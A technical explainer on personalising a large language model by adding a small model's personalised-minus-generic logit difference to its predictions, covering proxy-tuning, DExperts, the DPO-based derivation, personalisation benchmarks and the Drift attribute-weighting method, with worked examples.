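# Steering a Large Language Model Toward a User's Preferences with a Small Model's Logits

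## How a small model's predictions can correct a large model's

Steering with a small model's logits adapts a large language model to one person without changing the large model's weights. The large model predicts the next piece of text as it would for anybody. A much smaller model, which may run on a phone or a laptop, also predicts it twice, once with information about the user and once without. The difference between these two predictions is the correction, which the method adds to the large model's prediction before picking the next piece of text. The small model supplies only this adjustment for the user, so the output still draws on the large model's knowledge and fluency.

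*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) and then *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used this arithmetic to transfer the effects of general training, such as learning to follow instructions, from a small model to a large one that had not been trained that way. Later work used one user's data instead of general training. A developer can fine-tune the small model on that data, which means training it further so that its weights change, or put the data in the small model's prompt.

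### Logits and probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

probability of v = exp(logit of v) / sum of exp(logit of w) over all tokens w

The log-probability of token v is its logit minus the log of the softmax denominator. The denominator is the same for every token, so at any one step logits and log-probabilities differ by a constant. Adding a constant, such as 5, to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, which is why papers on this subject switch between logits and log-probabilities without comment.

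The program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Each prediction depends on the text before it, so a correction that changes one token also affects every later prediction.

### What personalisation asks for

Someone who ends emails with "Cheers" would like drafts that end the same way. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test set that much of this field uses, defines personalising a model as conditioning its output on the user as well as on the request. A profile represents the user. In *LaMP*, it is a list of past inputs together with the outputs that the user wrote or approved.

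Past writing of this kind is the most common form of user data, and it shows a person's habits without the person having to describe them. A stated preference, such as "keep it short and skip the jargon", is far easier to collect, but it depends on people knowing what they like. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite psychological research in *Drift* to argue that most people cannot put their more complex preferences into words, and that what people say they prefer often differs from what they actually favour.

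Their alternative is to watch people choose. A user reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and the record shows which response won but not why. To turn such choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward r and

probability of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A's reward is 1 higher than the other option's, the user picks A about 73% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so raising both by the same amount doesn't change it.

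### The formula and a worked example

Write L(v) for the probability that the large model gives to token v, G(v) for the probability from the small generic model, which lacks the user's information, and P(v) for the probability from the small personalised model, which has it. The steered prediction is

N(v) = L(v) × (P(v) / G(v))^s / Z

The exponent s is the strength, and Z is the sum of the numerators over all tokens, which makes the result add up to one. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

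log N(v) = log L(v) + s × (log P(v) − log G(v)) − log Z

The bracketed term is the correction. Adding the same constant to every token's logit doesn't change the softmax, so logits can replace the log-probabilities. The procedure is then to add s times the small models' logit difference to the large model's logits and apply softmax. Liu and colleagues write it this way with s equal to 1. The models' vocabularies must match because the logits are added token by token.

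Suppose the three models have reached the end of an email and only three sign-offs are possible.

| Token | Large | Small generic | Small personalised | Ratio P/G | Result, strength 1 | Result, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regards | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Cheers | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Sincerely | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

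At strength 1, the products are 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 and 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.20. Dividing each by their sum, 0.74, gives the column of results. "Cheers" moves from last place to first, but its lead is small because the large model's preference for "Regards" still affects the result. Strength 2 squares the ratios before multiplying.

At strength 2, "Cheers" gets a probability of 0.80, which is higher than any of the three models assigned it and so higher than any average of them could be. Because the correction can exceed all three models, a high strength can push text past what the user's own data supports. Averaging would also bring in the small model's general weaknesses, whereas this method cancels whatever the small model's two predictions have in common. If the user's information makes no difference to the small model at some step, every ratio is 1 and the large model's prediction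 is unchanged.

Liu and colleagues point out that the same sum can be grouped differently. It then starts from the small personalised model's logits and adds the effect of greater size as a correction, measured as the large model's logits minus the small generic model's. At strength 1, the two groupings give identical numbers.

Ratios of probabilities are unreliable for very unlikely tokens. If the small generic model gives a token one chance in 100,000 and the personalised model gives it one in 1,000, the formula multiplies that token's probability by 100, even though both estimates are close to noise. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung et al., 2025) contrasts a personalised model with its own base version, and guards against this problem by considering only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

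### Where the formula comes from

Multiplying by a ratio may look like a convenient trick, but it is also the exact answer to an optimisation problem. Fix a prompt and let y be a complete response. Write ref(y) for the probability of y under the starting model, r(y) for the reward of y, and π(y) for its probability under the adapted model. The aim is to choose π so as to maximise

average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π, ref)

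Here KL(π, ref) is the KL divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/ref(y)). It measures how much the adapted model differs from the starting one, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. With no penalty, the best π would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the solution in full. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average under π of

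log(π(y)/ref(y)) − r(y)/β

We can define a new distribution q(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses. Then log ref(y) + r(y)/β equals log q(y) + log Z, so the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π, q) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are the same. The best π is therefore q, which is the starting model reweighted by exp(r(y)/β).

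The next step runs this result backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(q(y)/ref(y)) + β × log Z

Anyone with a tuned model and its untuned original can thus work out a reward that the tuned model maximises. Z is impossible to compute in practice because it sums over every possible text, but it is the same for all responses to a given prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. This cancellation makes direct preference optimisation (DPO) work. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the log-ratio, called the "implicit reward", for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and train a language model directly on pairwise choices, with no separate reward model.

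Steering takes the implicit reward from the small pair and spends it on the large model. Let β₁ be the penalty for the small model and β₂ the penalty for the large one. Putting r(y) = β₁ × log(P(y)/G(y)) into the solution, with the large model as the starting point, gives

N(y) ∝ L(y) × (P(y)/G(y))^(β₁/β₂)

This is the shared formula, and the strength is a ratio of two penalties. Setting the strength to 2 is equivalent to halving the large model's penalty for changing its predictions. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) states the same equivalence for its own strength setting.

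The sign-off example shows the trade-off between reward and divergence. If the sign-off is the entire response, the reward is the log-ratio and the penalty is 1, then the score is the average reward minus the divergence from the large model. The unchanged large model has an average reward of −0.56 and no divergence, so it scores −0.56. Always writing "Cheers" has a reward of 1.10 and a divergence of 2.30, for a score of −1.20. The formula's mixture has an average reward of 0.04 and a divergence of 0.34, for a score of −0.30, and no other mixture of the three sign-offs scores higher.

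This justifies less than the algebra might suggest. Mitchell and colleagues observe that any fine-tuned model is optimal for some reward, namely its own log-ratio, which makes the result general but also nearly true by definition. It guarantees that the small personalised model is optimal for the implicit reward, but not that this reward matches what the user wants. For example, if the small model learned the user's typos along with their tone, its log-ratio rewards typos too.

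A related concern for Bu and colleagues is that the theory may not cover their personalised model, which they trained with ordinary fine-tuning and no KL penalty. They answer that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, acts like a penalty by keeping the model close to its starting point. This heuristic is plausible but unproven, because training only a few weights can still change a prediction a great deal. The identity does not depend on this heuristic, but a real penalty during training would tie the implicit reward to a reward that somebody chose on purpose.

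When the small model has the user's data in its prompt, the ratio involves no training. *SpecSteer* (Lv, Liang et al., 2026) interprets the ratio as pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the token becomes once the personal context is known. The formula is then a Bayesian update in which the large model supplies the prior and the small model supplies the evidence.

The update is correct if the user's information would change the large model's predictions in the same way that it changes the small model's. More precisely, let L⁺(v) be the prediction the large model would make if it had that information itself. At strength 1, the formula reproduces L⁺ if and only if the ratio L⁺(v)/L(v) is proportional to P(v)/G(v) across the vocabulary. Whether this holds depends on the particular models and users, so it can't be derived and only experiments can test it.

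### Whole responses and single tokens

The solution above is about complete responses, and every method that steers token by token departs from it. Sampling from the whole-response formula would require Z, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula to each token and renormalise at each step, and they call this an approximation. Hamidieh and colleagues give the exact relation between the two distributions:

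whole-response probability of y = token-by-token probability of y × (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ) / Z

Each Zᵢ is the normalising sum at step i, which was 0.74 in the sign-off example. The two distributions would coincide if the product of these sums were the same for every response, but it generally varies.

A two-word greeting shows what token-by-token steering leaves out. The large model starts with "Hi" or "Dear" with probability 0.5 each. The small generic and small personalised models agree on the first word and on what follows "Dear", so they make no correction in either place. After "Hi", the large model gives "mate" and "there" 0.5 each, the small generic model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and the small personalised model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Token-by-token steering opens with "Hi" half the time. The whole-response formula gives "Hi mate" a weight of 0.75, "Hi there" 0.125 and all responses starting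 with "Dear" a combined 0.5, so it opens with "Hi" 64% of the time. "Hi" is the better opening because the large model often follows it with "mate", which this user likes, but the token-by-token rule can't take that into account when it picks the first word.

The correction does partly account for how a response will continue. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the small tuned model is optimal for its reward, the log-ratio of an unfinished response tracks the reward to expect from finishing it. But this forecast assumes that the small model writes the rest. In the greeting example, the small generic model seldom follows "Hi" with "mate", so the small pair's forecast is the same for "Hi" and "Dear". The error arises because the large model continues differently. If the large model and the small generic model gave identical predictions, which would make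 the large model redundant, every normalising sum at strength 1 would equal 1 and the gap would vanish.

Judging longer stretches of text can reduce the problem. Zhou and colleagues leave the large model's token probabilities unchanged, sample several continuations of a set length from that model, keep those with the highest small-model log-ratio and continue from there. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, guidance from a pair of 7-billion-parameter models raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small models won only about 10% of the time. The pair came from training on general preferences, not on any one user's.

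Other papers redefine the problem instead. *CoSteer* (2025) and Lv and colleagues both set a separate objective for each token, with a reward for that token alone. In SpecSteer's version, the per-token formula becomes exact. This approach removes the question of how later text turns out from the objective without answering it.

The best measurement of the gap between the token-by-token and whole-response distributions suggests that it may matter little. Hamidieh and colleagues combined two, four or eight fine-tuned versions of one small model by the same log-ratio arithmetic, drew 64 responses to each of 16 prompts, and reweighted them to estimate what the whole-response distribution would have produced. The divergence between the two distributions grew from 0.62 to 2.72 nats (natural-log units) per 96-token response as they combined more models at higher strength. The reward, however, changed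 by at most 0.03 standard units. In all six settings, the token-by-token distribution was also closer than the whole-response one to a model trained on the combined reward with reinforcement learning.

That is reassuring about the approximation, with some reservations. In the hardest setting, the reweighted estimate is based on the equivalent of about seven responses per prompt. The responses were also short, and all the models were versions of the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so the experiment leaves out the mismatch between large and small models that the greeting example depends on.

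### What "training-free" covers

Papers in this area describe their methods as "training-free", "tuning-free" or needing no "additional training", but these phrases can mean quite different amounts of work. Strictly, they mean that no model's weights change. *CoSteer* meets that standard because its small model gets the personal context only through its prompt. Kim and colleagues' method also meets it, since it makes no gradient updates to any model, although it estimates a set of numerical weights for each user from that user's choices.

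In a looser sense, a method is training-free if only the large model stays untrained. Liu and colleagues fine-tune the small model or use one that is already fine-tuned. Bu and colleagues claim gains "without relying on external reward models or additional training procedures", but their method trains a LoRA adapter for each user and then trains it again with DPO, so "additional" must mean beyond those two rounds of training.

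When a user writes a new email, a prompted small model can take it into account at the next request, while a fine-tuned one has to be trained again. Even the strict methods have a strength setting that somebody must choose.

### Benchmarks, and what ROUGE can show

Most of the experiments use four sources of data. LaMP has seven tasks. Three are classification tasks (which paper an author will cite, how a user tags a film, how many stars a reviewer gives), and four are short writing tasks (headlines, paper titles, email subjects and tweets). The data can be split to test on new users or on later items from known users. As of June 2026, LaMP was still "the standard testbed" for personalisation through prompts, according to *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026). In the six tasks with public data, average profiles range from about 16 tweets to more than 180 reviews.

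*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to emails, paper abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. *CoGenesis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent users with profiles, experiences and writing tasks, about 200 of them for testing, and GPT-4 Turbo to grade how personal each response was. Because the two models are closely related, this setup may favour text in the style of that model family. PRISM consists of real people's preferences between responses, with an average of 19.5 examples per user. Kim and colleagues found six users with more than 50 annotated pairs to test on.

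LaMP's writing tasks and LongLaMP use ROUGE, which scores a generated text by its overlap in wording with a reference, here the text the user wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. The measure's main merit is that the reference is personal. But most of the words in an email depend on its subject rather than its author. If the draft and the reference each run to 100 words, changing "Regards" to the correct "Cheers" adds 0.01 to ROUGE-1. When Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a user's earlier reviews, its ROUGE-1 on new reviews rose by about that much, from 0.275 to 0.286. A small difference in ROUGE may therefore reflect a change that a user would notice at once, or it may mean nothing.

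The score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the user. On email subjects, Salemi and colleagues measured a ROUGE-1 of 0.379 with no profile and 0.587 with the best selection from the user's own emails. Adding one random item from the pool of all users' profiles already gave 0.473. That email was probably somebody else's, yet it produced nearly half of the apparent gain from personalisation, presumably because it showed the model what a subject line in this collection looks like. A fair test of personalisation therefore needs this kind of control as well as a comparison with the unassisted model.

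Different measures can give conflicting results for the same texts. On Reddit posts, Kumar and colleagues found that personal data lowered GPT-3.5's ROUGE-L score from 0.140 to 0.137 but raised its METEOR score, which also credits synonyms and shared word stems, from 0.153 to 0.208. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) replaces ROUGE with a language model judge on LongLaMP for a similar reason, and *CoSteer* adds human ratings.

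The choice of task, like the choice of measure, affects how well a test detects personalisation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, removing the personal context from GPT-4 Turbo's input cut its personalisation score from 7.71 to 3.79 on emails, but only from 8.47 to 7.94 on paper abstracts. Abstracts leave little room for personal style, so a method's high score on them may mainly reflect good abstract writing rather than personalisation.

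## Proxy-tuning: fine-tune the small model and transfer the difference

Proxy-tuning computes its correction by comparing a fine-tuned small model with a copy from before the fine-tuning. Most of the experiments transferred general skills rather than one user's habits, and used models that are now several generations old. They are still the most detailed evidence of what a large model can gain from a small model's training.

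### Experts and anti-experts

The formula began as a way to stop models from writing offensive text. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned one model, the "expert", on inoffensive online comments and another, the "anti-expert", on toxic ones. At each token, they subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, doubled the difference, and added it to the logits of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Unmodified GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts, and the steered version did so for 13%. With much smaller experts, the figure was 12%, but the text was less fluent.

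Most of the reduction in toxicity came from the contrast between the two models. The inoffensive expert alone still produced toxic text for 46% of prompts. Both models had learned what online comments look like, so subtracting one's logits from the other's cancelled most of what they had in common and left the difference in toxicity.

Later methods instead subtract a copy of the small model that hasn't been fine-tuned, which could be a weakness for personal data. Fine-tuning on one person's emails teaches a model what emails look like as well as how that person writes, and the correction includes both. Subtracting a model fine-tuned on other people's emails would be closer to the original design and might better isolate how the person writes.

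### What large-scale training adds

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula to find out which abilities come from which stage of training. Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples. Mitchell and colleagues' method, emulated fine-tuning, combines pretraining at one model size with fine-tuning at another. "Up-scaling" adds the effect of a small model's fine-tuning to a large pretrained model, as proxy-tuning does, while "down-scaling" adds the effect of a large model's fine-tuning to a small pretrained model.

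The experiments tested up-scaling and down-scaling in three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large models of up to 180 billion. GPT-4 graded the answers to 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum. On a scale where the small fine-tuned model scores 0 and the large fine-tuned model scores 1, up-scaling reached nearly 0.7 for factual accuracy but gained less in helpfulness. Down-scaling improved mainly helpfulness. Factual knowledge therefore seems to come mainly from large-scale pretraining, while large-scale fine-tuning does more to make answers helpful.

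The factuality scores are rough. GPT-4 and human checkers agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error, although the researchers usually sided with GPT-4 when they reviewed a sample of the disagreements.

If the same division holds for personal data, a steered model should keep most of the large model's knowledge. But the correction can contain only what the small model learned from the user's data, and a large model fine-tuned on the same data might have learned more.

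### The equation and its two readings

Liu and colleagues gave proxy-tuning its name and tested it on standard benchmarks. Their equation is the shared formula at strength 1, with its two groupings:

large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned) = small tuned + (large untuned − small untuned)

Proxy-tuning can be read as a large model plus a tuning shift, which suggests comparing the result with the untuned large model. It can also be read as a small tuned model plus the benefit of scale, which suggests comparing the result with the small tuned model. Anyone using the method already has that model and could run it alone with much less compute.

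The method needs the large model's logits but not its weights, and Liu and colleagues applied a restricted version to GPT-3.5. Running the three models one after another took about 1.5 times as long as running a directly tuned 70-billion-parameter (70B) model, and about 2.4 times as long when the large model was 13B. Running them in parallel removed most of the delay but required three processors instead of one.

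### The Llama 2 experiments

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues transferred instruction-following from Llama 2's 7B chat model to the untuned 13B and 70B models. They then compared the results with Meta's own chat models at those sizes. Every model answered without worked examples in its prompt and always chose the most probable token. These are the scores at 70B, in percent:

| Test | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B tuned | Gap closed |
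|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm: wins against an older OpenAI model | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM: grade-school maths | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen: toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA: multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA: open answers, both true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

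The "gap closed" is the improvement from steering divided by the improvement from direct tuning. Liu and colleagues report averages of 91% at 13B and 88% at 70B. The last column, calculated from the rounded scores, averages 87%. The 70B average includes near-perfect results on tone and safety and a much weaker one on maths, where the steered model solved 32.0% of problems and the directly tuned model solved 51.8%.

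The averages are also high largely because the untuned models start low. An untuned model often fails to answer the question at all, so almost any instruction tuning produces a big gain. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone would close about 76% of the gap at 70B and 87% at 13B. Adding the large model closes only about 11 more percentage points of the gap at 70B and 5 at 13B.

If the gap is measured from the small tuned model, as Mitchell and colleagues do, steering the 70B model closes 70% of it on AlpacaFarm, 31% on maths and 27% on multiple-choice truthfulness. These figures are a better guide for personalisation, where the large model usually follows instructions already and steering has no such easy gap to close.

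### Where steering beat direct tuning

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. Classifiers judged 92.3% of the steered 70B model's open answers to be truthful, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model. The steered model's answers were informative slightly less often (92.8% versus 93.8%). The 13B results showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages when it changes the weights.

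That may be right, but the multiple-choice scores are evidence against it. When the model had to choose one answer, direct tuning scored 68.3% and proxy-tuning 59.2%. The steered model's advantage on open questions may therefore come more from how it phrases its answers, for example by disputing a false premise, than from its factual knowledge.

Of the three models in the steered system, only the small chat model received a system prompt asking for honest, careful answers. Some of the correction on this test therefore came from that prompt, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of fine-tuning.

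### Where the small model did better alone

The method did worst on programming. Liu and colleagues used a 7B Llama 2 model that had been extensively trained further on code to steer the general 13B model. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed its tests. On CodexEval, a set of short Python problems, the steered 13B model solved 65.7%, while the 7B code model solved 68.9% on its own. On DS-1000, which uses questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, the steered model solved 42.8% and the code model 53.6%. The steered 70B model slightly outperformed the 7B code model on CodexEval, at 70.7%, but still fell short of it on DS-1000, at 50.6%.

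Their explanation uses the second reading of the equation, in which the difference between the large and small untuned models represents the benefit of more *general* pretraining. That benefit may not help a model that has already specialised in code. This hypothesis suggests a risk for personal data too. If a small model has learned a user's niche very well, a general large model could dilute what it learned.

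*CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem on six narrow tasks, including trivia, grammar judgements and sorting news by topic. The steered Llama 2 13B model averaged 70.58% accuracy, almost the same as the tuned 7B model alone (70.62%), while tuning the 13B model directly reached 76.49%. On one set of science questions, the steered 13B model was less accurate than the untuned 13B model.

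He and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the small model's own errors, but the final prediction depends on all three models. They therefore compute the combined prediction during training and adjust the small model to make that prediction more accurate. This raised the average modestly, to 72.99%, and left more than half of the gap to direct tuning. The method also requires the large model's logits for every training example. If the large model runs in the cloud, getting them would normally mean sending the user's writing to the provider.

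Proxy-tuning can still work when the small model is trained on a narrow task. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on trivia questions, it scored 55.8% alone and 62.7% when steering the 70B model, close to the 63.1% from tuning the 70B model directly. Steering the 13B model gave only 55.9%, so a 13B model may not be enough of an improvement on a 7B one to justify running three models. Fine-tuning on maths problems gave 40.6% alone and 53.9% when steering the 70B model, compared with 67.9% for direct tuning.

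The maths experiment also showed that steering can transfer a rigid format. The training solutions put the final answer after four hash marks, a convention that only the small model had learned. More than 99.7% of the steered models' solutions followed it. This result is encouraging for personalisation, because a fixed sign-off or a preferred layout for meeting notes is a similar habit.

It also shows a drawback of filtering out unlikely tokens. *DExperts* keeps only tokens that are already reasonably likely under the large model, and such a filter could remove a user's nickname or an unusual spelling before the correction could promote it.

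### Results on newer models

In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) later steered the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1B OLMo 2 models, using a technique that allows for different vocabularies. On grade-school maths, the combination scored 76.6%, compared with 55.3% for the untuned large model and 51.9% for the small tuned model. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how well a model answers open-ended requests, it scored 33.5%, the same as the small tuned model. This fits the earlier finding that helpfulness depends more on the scale of fine-tuning than on the scale of pretraining.

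*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) transferred a more complex skill, the habit of working through a problem at length and checking for mistakes. Steering with a 1.5B reasoning model raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score on six maths, science and coding tests from 35.0% to 42.5%. Two directly trained versions of the large model averaged 51.7% and 60.2%, so steering closed 45% of the gap to the first and 30% of the gap to the second. Both shares are much lower than the Llama 2 averages, which were also measured from the untuned large model.

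In an independent test, *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compared proxy-tuning with other ways of combining models on 11 reasoning and knowledge tasks. Proxy-tuning averaged 53.2% with Llama 2 and 61.2% with Gemma 2. Averaging the predictions of the untuned large model and the small tuned model gave 48.0% with Llama 2 and 65.9% with Gemma 2, so the more principled formula doesn't always beat plain averaging.

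### Which tokens change

Proxy-tuning leaves the large model's most probable token unchanged at most positions. In the instruction-following experiments, Liu and colleagues found that it changed the 13B model's most probable token at 13.5% of positions in maths solutions and 17.3% in AlpacaFarm answers. The changes were most frequent near the start of a response, but proxy-tuning only the first few tokens didn't work well because the untuned model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

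"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" measured how much steering raised the probability of common tokens in the TruthfulQA answers. The tokens with the largest increases included "Here", "Additionally" and "While", along with words from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth". These words set the tone and structure of an answer, and few of them carry facts.

Similarly, within equations in maths solutions, steering affected the choice of what to calculate more than the result. In a step such as 16 − 3 = 13, the left side requires that choice, and the right side follows from it. Steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right.

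Fei and colleagues tested whether small and large tuned models make similar predictions at the positions where tuning matters. They selected positions where the large tuned model's top token was not among the untuned model's top three, and checked whether it was among the small tuned model's top three. The small tuned model's top three included it 58% to 88% of the time for Llama 2 and Gemma 2, depending on the task, but only 38% to 47% of the time for OLMo.

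The better figures help explain why a small model's correction can work for instruction-following. Small and large chat models from the same family go through similar training towards the same polite, orderly style. One person's habits are less standard, and a small model might learn different ones than a large model would, so this level of agreement may not hold for personal data.

### Choosing the strength

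The main Llama 2 experiments used a strength of 1, but Liu and colleagues also tried values from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA. Truthfulness kept rising with strength, while informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then fell, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline more questions. In *DExperts*, a strength of 3.2 raised the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts from 50% to 94%, but made the text noticeably less fluent by an automatic measure.

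*ProxyThinker* (2025) tested strengths from 0.1 to 1.5 on models that reason about images. Values up to 1 improved on the unsteered large model, but performance dropped towards that of the small tuned model as the strength approached 1.5. At very high strengths, the large model has almost no influence, and the formula selects the token with the highest ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned small model's.

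A system can also apply several corrections at once. Mitchell and colleagues trained one small model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then varied the weight on each correction while generating text. This moved the answers smoothly between the two goals without retraining. A user might adjust formality and brevity in the same way if someone had trained a small model for each.

### Training the small model on one user

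None of the small models in these experiments was trained on a single person's data. Some were ready-made chat or code models, and the maths and trivia models were fine-tuned on about 7,500 and 88,000 examples, respectively. No company will have released a small model that writes like a particular user, so personal proxy-tuning has to begin by training one, but the large model still needs no training.

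According to Bu and colleagues, the usual way to fine-tune a model for a user is to train a LoRA module on the user's past requests and responses, so that the model assigns higher probability to what the user wrote. For proxy-tuning, the module would be added to the small model. The small model gives the personalised prediction with the module on and the generic one with it off, so the device has to store only one full set of weights.

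The amount of data is a bigger worry. In the most encouraging result, *DExperts* matched the strongest rival method at reducing toxicity after training on about 650 toxic comments for three minutes on one graphics processor. Someone with 180 long reviews may have written a comparable amount of text, but someone with 16 tweets has not. Toxicity is also a trait that thousands of people's comments share, so this result is weak evidence of how much writing a model needs to learn one person's style.

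Proxy-tuning takes further compute because the small model must be retrained as the user's data changes. *CoSteer* makes this criticism and includes proxy-tuning among its baselines for personal writing.

The trained small model can remain useful after the large one is replaced. Zhang and colleagues used the same 1.5B reasoning model to steer large models from four developers, after matching up their vocabularies. If a provider released a new large model, a user could, in principle, keep the same personal module and apply its correction to the new model immediately, though the best strength for the correction might change.

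## Drift: learn a user's preferences from a few dozen choices

Twenty choices between pairs of responses are far too little data to fine-tune even a small model in the usual way. Drift, a method by Kim and colleagues, can work with so little data because it starts from a fixed list of general attributes, such as "concise" and "emotional", and uses the person's choices only to set the weight of each attribute. It doesn't need to train the small model either, because it can prompt the model to be concise or emotional.

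Drift also requires less of the small model than proxy-tuning does, because the small model doesn't have to learn one person's habits. But Drift can express only what its attributes cover. For example, combining "formal" and "concise" can't convey to the large model that someone signs off with "Cheers".

### Scoring responses with prompts

The neutral prompt is "You are an AI assistant." Each attribute has its own variant, such as "You are an emotional AI assistant." To score a finished response y on an attribute, the program runs the small model under both prompts and compares how likely each makes the response:

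score of y on attribute i = log P(y, attribute prompt i) − log P(y, neutral prompt)

The small model is more likely to produce a reply that opens with "Oh no, I'm so sorry!" when it is told to be emotional, so that reply gets a positive score on that attribute. A dry list of figures becomes less likely and gets a negative score. The score is an implicit reward that compares the same model under two prompts, instead of comparing a tuned model with its untuned original.

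Kim and colleagues wrote 41 attribute prompts. Some concern style (formal, vivid, internet slang), some expertise (engineering, sociology), and others values or outlook (utilitarian, pessimistic, eco-friendly). Adding an attribute requires writing a one-sentence prompt but no new data.

### From choices to weights

Drift assumes that a user's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its attribute scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the user picks one response over another then depends on the weighted sum of the differences between their scores. Kim and colleagues simplify the problem by maximising that sum directly, added up over all the user's choices, instead of the probability. If dᵢ is the total of the preferred-minus-rejected differences on attribute i, the task is to find the weights that maximise

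w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Doubling every weight would double this total, so without a limit there is no best answer. Drift therefore requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which makes the list of weights a vector of length 1. The total equals the length of w times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. The data fix the length of d, and the constraint fixes the length of w, so the total is largest when the two vectors point the same way:

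wᵢ = dᵢ / √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

The program adds up the differences and rescales them, with no training loop.

This example uses three attributes and three choices. In the first choice, the preferred response scores 1 on "concise" and the rejected one scores −2, a difference of 3. Each of the other entries is also the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's.

| | Concise | Emotional | Formal |
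|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Choice 2 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Choice 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | −3 | 2 |
| Weight (sum ÷ 7) | 0.86 | −0.43 | 0.29 |

The divisor is √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7. These weights give a total of 7, while putting all the weight on "concise" would give 6. To predict a new choice, the program multiplies each score difference by its weight, adds the products, and checks whether the sum is positive. The weights predict choices 1 and 2 correctly but get choice 3 wrong (its sum is −0.71), as expected for someone who usually wants short, unemotional answers but made an exception.

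The shortcut has drawbacks. In the Bradley–Terry model, a choice that the weights already predict with near certainty has little further influence, but Drift counts every difference in full, so one comparison with extreme scores can outweigh several ordinary ones. The formula also ignores overlap between attributes. If "concise" and "direct" reward much the same responses, both get a large weight, and the steering counts the same preference twice. And because the weight vector always has length 1, a user who picked at random would get as strong a profile as one with firm tastes.

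Logistic regression, a standard way to fit such weights, would in principle handle overlapping attributes better. Kim and colleagues tried it on one PRISM user and found it unstable and less accurate when examples were few. They attribute this to regression labeling each response as good or bad, although a preference is always relative to the alternative. Another likely reason is that a few dozen examples are too few to separate the effects of 41 overlapping attributes, so a cruder formula that doesn't try to separate them makes fewer mistakes.

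### Steering the large model

When the large model writes, the small model runs alongside it under the neutral prompt and under each attribute prompt. The steered logit of a token is

large model's logit + (1/β) × sum over attributes of wᵢ × (small model's logit under prompt i − its logit under the neutral prompt)

This is the shared formula with several weighted corrections instead of one. The strength is 1/β. Kim and colleagues set β to 0.5, so the strength is 2.

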